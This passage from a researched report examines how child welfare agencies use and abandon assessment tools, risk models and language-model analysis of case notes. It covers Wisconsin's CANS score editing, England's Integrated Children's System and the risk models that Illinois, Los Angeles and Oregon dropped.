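| Caseworkers | Keeping a foster home that the child might otherwise lose | Fewer services to arrange; matching the only placement with space |
| Clinical therapists | Payment for treatment | Little or none |

### Recommending homes that do not exist

Everyone the researchers interviewed said that most placement decisions depend on which good homes have space. CANS does not account for this. If it recommends a residential centre and every centre is full, staff change the scores until the recommendation matches a group home or foster home with a free bed, even if the people there are not equipped to look after the child.

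Staff raise some scores to increase a payment and lower others to fit a vacancy, so the state cannot correct the data by assuming that every score is too high. An official who used the scores to decide how many residential places to fund would probably underestimate demand, because the lowered scores leave some of it out.

Sixteen of the 20 participants said they had to use the type of placement that CANS recommended, although children were more likely to be stable and well with relatives. Relatives' homes must also meet every licensing and safety rule, and some relatives cannot afford the repairs or a move.

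The same share, 80%, said that CANS had harmed social work practice because it does not account for trauma. The agency trains its staff to ask what happened to a child and what triggers the child's distress, but CANS records only the child's behavior in the past 30 days. One child in the study became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. The form had no place for a predictable crisis, so staff raised the scores in advance.

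A therapist at the agency pointed out another problem with comparing scores over time. Children often behave worse when they start therapy, because they are facing things they had avoided. Someone who sees only the scores could conclude that the therapy has failed.

These are the opinions of 16 people at one agency, and the researchers did not measure whether children fared worse because of CANS. Only two of the 20 participants were case managers, since the researchers sought out experienced staff and most case managers leave within two years. The rest were mainly supervisors and specialists in finding children permanent homes. The study is therefore a weak guide to how new caseworkers see the tool, but it shows that people in charge of cases also disliked it. The main disagreement here was between the agency and the state that set its rules.

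### Repair work

Saxena and Guha call the staff's response "repair work", a term technology researchers use for the labour that keeps a faulty system going. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to adjust the scores to get a higher payment without attracting attention. "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm," the agency's programme director said. She argued that staff had always had to interpret policy and bend it to make it work for people.

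Her argument is close to Lipsky's account of how frontline workers make policy. But staff who edit scores hide their discretion, while Allegheny County's call screeners use theirs openly when they override a risk score. The county can therefore count overrides and study where its tool goes wrong, whereas Wisconsin's data don't show when a caseworker thought the recommendation was unworkable.

Editing the scores also sent some children to therapy they did not need, because the same scores that raised the payment triggered services, which an underfunded system had to pay for. An exaggerated score can also leave a false account of a child's mental health on file. A state auditor could reasonably object to payments based on altered assessments, even if the motive was kind. The agency's data specialists showed the researchers several cases in which the payment had kept rising, the opposite of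 what policymakers had expected.

A tool can also create work for people who don't use it. The same agency uses an algorithm that estimates a foster child's risk of sex trafficking and refers children to a specialist team. The team received a very large number of referrals but no extra staff, so the children who most needed its help got less attention.

Even without repairs, keeping records takes up much of the job. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2022) reports a Midwestern agency's estimate that its child welfare staff spent about half their time on documentation. The researchers used software to find recurring subjects in more than 9,000 case notes about 310 families. Much of the work in the notes never appears in an assessment score. Staff drove children to visits and noted how long they cried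 on the way. They went to court with parents confused by the process, got medical consent from birth parents for children living with foster parents, and sorted out video calls during the pandemic.

An agency that judges its workload from scores and case counts will miss most of this, so it may overestimate how much time caseworkers have for another form.

### A simple tool that needed a lot of support

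The Wisconsin agency also had a tool that its staff mostly liked. Its directors worried that only some teams used the trauma-informed approach, so the agency designed its own tool, 7ei, short for "seven essential ingredients". A team discusses a case together and scores seven areas, including the child's exposure to trauma, relationships and triggers for distress, and how much support the caregivers have.

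Supervisors use 7ei to see whether a case is improving. It does not predict an outcome or set a payment. If the score for "regulation", which concerns the triggers of serious distress, starts to fall, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on next steps. The scores link to the team's case notes, so a director who sees a change can look up the reason.

In the interviews, 75% of participants said that decisions at the agency started from 7ei. One supervisor said she most valued the conversations it prompted, because the team might begin with a child's history and later see how it explained the child's current behaviour. Her comment suggests that much of the benefit came from the meetings, but nobody has tested whether they would have worked as well without scores.

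The tool was one part of a four-part programme. The agency also paid for continuing training in trauma, specialist supervision that included a national expert, and meetings at which experienced staff advised caseworkers. It trained only one person in each team to score the tool, so the others could concentrate on the discussion.

Saxena and Guha conclude that 7ei led to better results for families, but their evidence is what staff told them, and one of their interviewees managed the programme. Staff also described limits to 7ei. Even if a family did everything the team asked, the district attorney might still oppose the child's return because of a parent's criminal record. The programme director added that the agency could hire only new graduates, who were still learning how to question a family and read a situation.

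Wisconsin uses CANS scores, but not 7ei scores, to set foster parents' payments, so comparing the two tools does not show that agencies should build their own. If payments depended on 7ei scores, staff would probably start to edit those too. Wisconsin could reduce the editing of CANS by setting payments in some other way, but officials would have to find another fair method, and haggling between caseworkers and foster parents could be even less consistent. A separate payment system would not create more foster homes either.

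The comparison is awkward for an agency that wants to save money, because the Wisconsin staff valued the tool that took up their time in meetings, while the tool policymakers expected to cut costs led to unnecessary therapy and rising payments. The researchers did not calculate what either tool cost, but meetings can take a lot of time. A supervisor at the agency oversees about 140 cases. If five people met for an hour on each case twice a year, the meetings would take roughly 1,400 staff hours, or about three-quarters of a full-time post, for a team of six to eight case managers.

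That time may be well spent if it prevents bad decisions or helps keep new caseworkers. But an agency that buys a tool because it is short of staff time is likely to cut the training and discussion first, and these may be why 7ei was useful.

### England's Integrated Children's System

Social workers across England and Wales had similar trouble in the 2000s. According to Digital Health's *Munro review calls for new ICT systems* (2011), the government introduced the Integrated Children's System after the Laming inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, a child whom several London agencies had failed to protect. The government wanted agencies to share information better, but at first it gave councils little say in the system.

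The system took social workers through fixed steps and recorded whether they met the deadlines. They had one day to decide what to do about a referral and seven days to complete an initial assessment, which included seeing the child. The assessment form was typically ten pages long, with more than 20 free-text boxes, and each child in a family needed a separate record.

The fullest account of how staff coped is Wastell, White and Broadhurst's *The Chiasmus of Design*. It draws on about 240 days of observation, 60 interviews and ten focus groups in five authorities. In all five, social workers filled in the beginning and end of the form but skipped the middle, which was about the child. They copied text between siblings' records and kept it vague enough to fit every child. The system locked each entry after 24 hours, and staff seldom asked for the special permission they then needed to correct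 a badly worded note.

The deadlines also affected decisions about children. One team leader with 50 new contacts to clear by the end of the day said her team was "looking to close cases not open them". Busy teams tended to treat anonymous calls as malicious. The researchers heard that staff routinely took no action on referrals about children over 13, on the assumption that children that age were resilient. One manager pointed out that staff had to record only whether the child "has been seen", so a social worker could answer yes if a teacher had seen the child.

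Some workarounds were safer. A team might mark an assessment as complete to meet the target but keep the case open while it gathered more information. Staff could do this only as long as inspectors did not notice.

Wastell and colleagues blame the design of the system, but heavy workloads also contributed. Teams with fewer referrals and better resources met the same deadlines without such risky shortcuts. The deadlines were government policy, and a council could have enforced them on paper, but the software made them much harder to escape. In one authority, it displayed traffic lights showing how much time was left.

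The researchers describe their own tone as polemical, and one of them sat on the government's Social Work Task Force, but other evidence supports them. A separate evaluation of four pilot sites, *An exemplary scheme?*, found substantial problems, including in how social workers spent their time. In 2008 the union UNISON warned that some staff were avoiding the system whenever they could. In *When policy o'erleaps itself*, a later article from the same research, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) blamed rigid performance management and a model of practice that central government had prescribed. Social workers had complained during the pilots, but according to Wastell and colleagues, officials put the complaints down to teething troubles.

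During a first assessment, social workers spent only 13% of their time with the family and 87% on paperwork and recording, according to a Local Government Association spokeswoman in Local Government Lawyer's *Munro criticises 'tickbox' child protection regime, but recommends retention of inspections*. This shows why they felt tied to their desks, but without a comparable figure from before the system, we cannot tell how much of the paperwork was new.

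Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, then reviewed child protection for the government. Her first report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2010), argued that tools "always change the task in some way", though people wrongly think of them as making an existing task easier. The Integrated Children's System had created repeated data entry, and staff could not bypass it.

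By the time the UK government's *Munro Review* published its final report in 2011, ministers had dropped the requirement to use the system. Munro warned that this would not be enough, because most councils' software still followed the old design. Many social workers also told her that systems their own councils had bought were getting in the way of their work. She recommended that designers normally put frontline workers' needs ahead of managers' wish for data when the two clash.

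Munro also thought councils were wrong to target administrative staff first for savings, which she called "often a false economy". She described how the London borough of Hackney had reorganised its social workers into small units, each with a coordinator who did all the data entry. An evaluation found that social workers there spent more time with families, and the share of agency staff fell from 50% to 7%. Hackney had changed its recruitment and working methods at the same time, so these improvements cannot all be attributed to the coordinators. Stephen Morgan had wanted this kind of administrative help in Dumfries and Galloway before he settled for software.

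A modern transcription tool would fill in a ten-page form much faster than a social worker could in 2008. But a team would still have only seven days to find a teenager who is never at home, and the tool could make a long form seem quick enough to keep.

### Getting some use out of the notes

Language models can also read records, so agencies might get more use from all this writing. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested this with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. It provided 52,748 case notes on 720 families, whose cases had lasted between five and 840 days. Because the notes were sensitive, the researchers ran a small language model, Llama 3.1, on their own equipment.

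Caseworkers at the agency write a plan with each family in the first month, listing what the family and the agency will do. The researchers tested whether software could track the plan through the case notes, and it identified subjects fairly well. Using a program that groups similar passages, they found that plans and notes shared most of their themes, such as parenting, custody and mental health. A language model could then pick out these themes in individual notes.

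The themes showed why some cases lasted so long. In the longest cases, the notes had less and less to do with the plan as new problems appeared. For example, a plan might aim to improve how a father talks to his child, but then he is put under house arrest and cannot visit. Agency staff on the research team thought a prompt to revisit an outdated plan could be useful. But to find this pattern, a researcher first went through about 6,000 notes and marked the ones related to the plan, which a short-staffed agency is unlikely to do.

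The language model was much worse at making those judgements itself. For 100 families, the researchers asked it whether each note showed work on something in the plan and compared its answers with the researcher's. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Length of case | Kappa | Unrelated notes that the model wrongly marked as relevant |
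|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38% |

A manager relying on these answers would think difficult cases were closer to their plans than they were. The model also missed about one relevant note in seven, often because it did not recognise a hospital's initials or a local mental health term. It tended to count any mention of "safety" or "support" as relevant. The researchers had removed people's names, so the model could not always tell whether the right parent had done something.

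A better model would probably avoid some of these mistakes. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the researchers used a version that was small even then. An agency could also give the model a list of local services and abbreviations. No caseworker used the software on a live case, so the study shows only what might help them.

A better model would not settle what counts as progress. One plan called for the agency to get two separated parents to work with a mediator, but they were so hostile to each other that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them. The researcher did not know whether to count this as progress and asked colleagues at the agency. They said that managers might not count it, because mediation is not part of a caseworker's job, but that caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family.

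## What makes an agency change or drop a tool?

Wisconsin's caseworkers edited the scores partly because only the state could change the tool. In most agencies, directors and politicians have the power to change or stop a tool, as does the supplier where a company owns the software. Directors and politicians have stopped several child welfare risk scores, usually because the predictions looked poor or the tool had become a political problem. Frontline objections contributed in at least one case, in Illinois, but they do not seem to have been the deciding factor in any of the best-documented cases.

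### Staff usually join at the pilot

At the American agencies that Kawakami and colleagues studied, frontline workers mostly became involved when a finished tool was piloted, after others had decided what it would predict and when a worker could disagree with it. Frontline managers sometimes joined a little earlier, when developers asked them whether the most heavily weighted variables made sense. That check can catch an obvious mistake, but a manager may find every variable sensible and still think the model predicts the wrong thing.

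The pilots produced little criticism. One frontline worker said colleagues ran the tool without really evaluating it, and guessed that they feared insulting the developers, lacked the time to notice problems, or did not understand what feedback the developers wanted. Any of these could explain the lack of criticism, which the agency could easily mistake for approval.

Workers wanted to help decide what the model should predict and how much discretion they would keep. One worker doubted that managers could speak for them, because people who have left casework may forget what the daily work is like. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools that found a similar pattern. Clinicians helped design 17 of them, but the intended users never became decision-makers.

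Agencies have some reason to wait until a pilot to ask staff for their views. People find it easier to comment on a working screen than on a proposal, and design meetings take staff away from cases. A pilot may be early enough for a transcription tool, since a social worker can judge the draft it produces, but the choices that matter most in a risk score do not appear on the screen.

### One director's objection

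An agency in the same study built a risk score for screening reports of child maltreatment but never used it because a director opposed it. According to the manager of the development team, the director came from a minority group, had been a teenage parent and had once been called into child services. She wondered how the algorithm would have affected her family and assumed it would not have helped. The manager thought the algorithm would have rated her as extremely low risk.

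The developers could have tested part of this disagreement by running the model on past cases involving teenage parents from minority groups, but the results would not have settled whether an agency should score such families at all. The manager, who wanted the tool, is the only source for the story, so the director may have had other reasons.

Several leaders and developers said that winning over other leaders was one of their biggest difficulties, because successive leaders had disagreed about AI. A director's veto can protect families from a bad tool, but it also makes policy depend on who holds the post. The veto was probably easier to use here because the agency had developed the tool itself.

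### Contracts that come before the tool

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology purchases in seven American cities. Their findings cover city services in general. The cities had to sign a contract before they could use paywalled software, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Three employees regretted the terms of a particular contract after the tool had caused harm. Another city struggled to reach its supplier and discovered that the contract allowed it only five support calls.

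City officials interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues also found it hard to know what to put in a contract before the tool existed. One city used software to rate the condition of its roads, and a council member noticed that it favoured some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the supplier refused because the information was proprietary. Officials thought that if they demanded stronger terms, suppliers would sell to somebody else.

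Suppliers also refused to share their training data, or separate accuracy figures for different groups of people, with the cities in the procurement study. One IT director, whose city required an AI review before any purchase, turned a product down when the supplier told her that basic performance figures were proprietary. In cities whose reviewers could not reject a product, many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

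Small purchases often escape review. Many cities let employees buy anything below a certain price with a government payment card, on the reasoning that expensive projects carry the most risk. But price is a poor guide to risk, because free and cheap AI tools fall under the limit and can still record a conversation about a child. Johnson and colleagues describe an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed what residents said.

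Suppliers can also add AI to software that a city already has. Several employees struggled to turn off such features or could not get the supplier to let them opt out. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. The city could leave because other video services exist, but an English council would find it much harder to abandon its children's case management system over an unwanted feature.

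The English evidence is similar. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute paper, draws on interviews with 29 experts and a workshop with 17 people. Local government buyers often lacked the expertise to test suppliers' claims, and some suppliers took advantage of this by exaggerating how widely and successfully other councils used their products. Data governance specialists sometimes joined only after the decision. Councils could be stuck in contracts that did not produce the promised results, with no clear way to get compensation. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but its participants include suppliers as well as frustrated buyers.

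Indiana's contract for its failed benefits system is an extreme case. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company still expected the state to keep to the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle.

### Illinois: poor predictions, alarmed staff and a new director

George Sheldon took over the Illinois child welfare department in 2015, after a series of child deaths. The Chicago Tribune reported that his reforms centred on Rapid Safety Feedback, a predictive risk model from two Florida organisations. The non-profit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, analysed the department's files and gave children named in abuse allegations a score from 1 to 100. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) quotes a newspaper passage saying that Sheldon had worked closely with Eckerd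 in Florida.

Sheldon's successor, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme in December 2017. She said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" and had missed the bad cases, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). The department's records were part of the problem. It had trouble linking investigations, and a model cannot learn from records that have been erased. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department was considering changes to the law so that it could keep records of past unproven allegations.

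Frontline caseworkers also received the alerts, and Miller's extract from the Tribune describes them as alarmed and overwhelmed. More than 4,100 children had a score of 90% or higher for death or serious injury. If those scores had been real probabilities, at least about 3,700 of these children would have died or been seriously injured, an implausible number.

Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a case matched past cases, not how likely the child was to die. It blamed the misunderstanding on confusing wording in the department's portal, which it said it had corrected at once. It also said that experienced staff trained on the model, not frontline caseworkers, should use the scores. Its reply addresses the frightening percentages but not Walker's complaint about missed cases.

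The Chronicle of Social Change lists the caseworkers' alarm among three factors behind the decision to end the risk model, the clearest sign that frontline reactions helped end one. But the reason Walker gave was accuracy, and she had not tied her own reforms to the contract. Since all three circumstances favored ending the model, nobody can tell whether the staff's alarm would have been enough under Sheldon.

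### Los Angeles County: false alarms, then another model

StateScoop's *Won’t somebody think of the children* reports that Los Angeles County began testing a risk model called AURA in 2014 and dropped it three years later, after officials said it was producing thousands of false positives. NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children, put the false positive rate at 95% in its 2017 blog post *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment*.

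If the figure means that 95% of the flags were wrong, the tool could still have been useful. Suppose 50 of 10,000 reported children later suffer a critical injury. If a tool flags 500 children, including 25 of those 50, then 95% of its flags are wrong, but the flagged children are ten times as likely to be critically injured as the average reported child (5% against 0.5%). That might justify having a specialist review the 500 cases, but it would not justify removing 500 children from home.

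Another reason, according to Redden and colleagues, was that the county could not see how the variables affected a family's score, because the system was proprietary. The decision also followed scrutiny from elected politicians. In September 2016 the county's Board of Supervisors asked for a report on predictive analytics and the existing assessment questionnaire. Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, delivered it the following May as *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017). The advocacy group reported that he urged a slow and cautious approach.

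The county still wanted to score families after giving up that product, and it adopted a different model. CSDA, a research centre at Auckland University of Technology, built the model from Los Angeles records and helped pilot it. The model calculates scores daily, and for the most complex investigations it suggests steps to the supervising social worker, such as consulting a specialist. In 2024 Los Angeles County was promoting a tool that sorts new investigations by how likely the family is to have further involvement with the system. These families are already under investigation, so a false alarm mostly means they get some extra attention.

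### Oregon and New Zealand: bias and politics

In May 2022, Oregon's child welfare managers emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the state's Safety at Screening Tool at the end of June. They said the purpose was to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. According to *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022), the department's spokesman would not say what the disparities were when asked for details. He said the algorithm was no longer necessary because it did not fit a new screening process built around a structured assessment tool.

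Oregon had modelled its tool on Allegheny County's but used only child welfare records and added a "fairness correction". A few weeks before the email, the Associated Press had reported that Allegheny's tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then questioned the department about racial bias. The spokesman said officials had been considering a change for a long time.

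Publicity probably affected at least the timing of Oregon's decision. But the published bias figures concerned another agency's tool, and Oregon's "extensive analysis" of its own tool is not described in detail. Leadership was unstable too, with the department about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years. Oregon had also paused a second model, meant to help decide when foster children could go home, because it lacked adequate data.

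Saxena and Guha say that Los Angeles County, Illinois and Oregon shut down their models because of racial bias and worse outcomes for families. That fits Oregon's stated reason, but officials in the other two places complained mainly about accuracy.

New Zealand stopped earlier in the process. Its government began exploring a model to identify children at risk of abuse and neglect in 2012, but in 2015 the minister of social development decided not to proceed after critics raised concerns. Redden and colleagues regard this as good practice because the decision came before the model could affect families. Stopping then also meant that nobody learned how the model would have performed in use.

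### What 61 cancelled systems have in common

Redden and colleagues, at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, searched for automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 and recorded every factor behind each decision, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
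| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical official review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

Only five of the systems were in child protection, while 32 were in policing and law. The researchers searched in 2020, before AI transcription tools reached social care. They relied on public documents and experts' knowledge, so they would have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly, which probably makes journalists and campaigners look more influential than they are.

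The list has no category for cost or objections from frontline staff. Either could have been counted under effectiveness or "other", but neither was common enough for the researchers to count separately. Cost may still lead councils to drop transcription tools, since they can let a licence lapse without announcing it.

Court action was more important in ending tools outside child protection, possibly because a person who loses a benefit has a decision to appeal, while a parent may never learn that a risk score influenced a call screener. Nine of the 19 legal cases were city councils passing bans, mostly on facial recognition, and the other ten were legal challenges, eight of which succeeded. Sixteen of the 19 concerned welfare or justice.

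Half of the 61 systems were already in use when the agency stopped them, and stopping could take years. Robodebt, Australia's automated system for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, sent thousands of wrong debt notices and ran for nearly four years despite reviews, media coverage and legal challenges. In England, ministers kept the Integrated Children's System compulsory for years after social workers first complained about it. Agencies may learn little from a withdrawal. Yoo and colleagues, citing a 2026 US Government Accountability Office report, say the Department of Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool used in suicide prevention without documenting the lessons.

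### Do the proposed remedies work?

Involving staff earlier would address the problem that frontline workers describe most directly. The best supporting example is the Wisconsin agency's 7ei, but it came with training and supervision, so the effect of designing the tool in-house is hard to isolate.

Yoo and colleagues would put social workers in jobs that control decisions about AI tools, including product management. They cite as a model NHS England, which requires software manufacturers and the organisations that use their products to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior registered clinician accountable for the safety documents. A council could give an experienced social worker the same responsibility for its AI tools. American research on procurement suggests that this person would need the power to refuse a purchase, because reviewers who could only advise were often overruled.

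Agencies can also use cheaper guides that list questions to discuss before choosing a tool, but their value depends on whether anyone can answer the questions. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public bodies, wrote a fact sheet asking suppliers about training data, testing and fairness, and some suppliers refused to fill it in. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that when suppliers did report accuracy, her department could not tell whether the figures were good.

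The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed 16 pieces of English procurement guidance and legislation and found more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit, which leaves buyers to work out what to measure. An American city official told Kawakami and colleagues that guidelines are often written as if a city had specialists it does not employ, such as an algorithm auditor. A good guide could still help leaders, lawyers and caseworkers agree on what a tool should predict before a supplier is involved, but it cannot provide missing expertise or authority.

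Public registers of algorithms have wide support. Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish them, and in 2021 the British government introduced a transparency standard under which public bodies describe the tools they use. Redden and colleagues make a reasonable case for registers, since in many of their examples the public learned of a system only when journalists found it. Earlier publicity might have led to earlier corrections. But these examples are evidence that secrecy does harm, and they don't test whether registers change what agencies do. A register that lists only launches would also leave out who stopped using a product and why, which is the most useful information for the next buyer.

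Central testing has a better record in England. What Works for Children's Social Care tested predictive models, with disappointing results, and gave every council evidence that few could have afforded to gather alone. The centre then argued that anyone promoting such tools should have to prove that they work.

Transcription tools may suit central testing better. A testing body could run the same invented visits through every product and compare the summaries for errors and bias. Machirori and Studman propose something broader, a national taskforce lasting at least three years that would study what councils buy, define success and write contract templates. Shared templates would help most with the bargaining problem, because a supplier cannot easily switch to less demanding customers if they all make the same demands.

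An agency can also ask outsiders to evaluate its trial of a tool. The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, software meant to predict crime, for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. The case comes from policing, but it is evidence that a public body can drop a tool because of an evaluation, before a scandal forces it to.

Agreements with unions could cover things that registers and tests do not, such as how a council uses the time saved and whether a worker may refuse a tool. The case for these agreements in social care, including the one UNISON's Welsh branch makes, still rests more on argument than on results. Unions represent staff, whose interests can differ from those of families, for example when a tool would expose poor decisions. An agreement might be most useful during a pilot, because a union representative can tell the developers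 that a tool is not working without naming the worker who said so.
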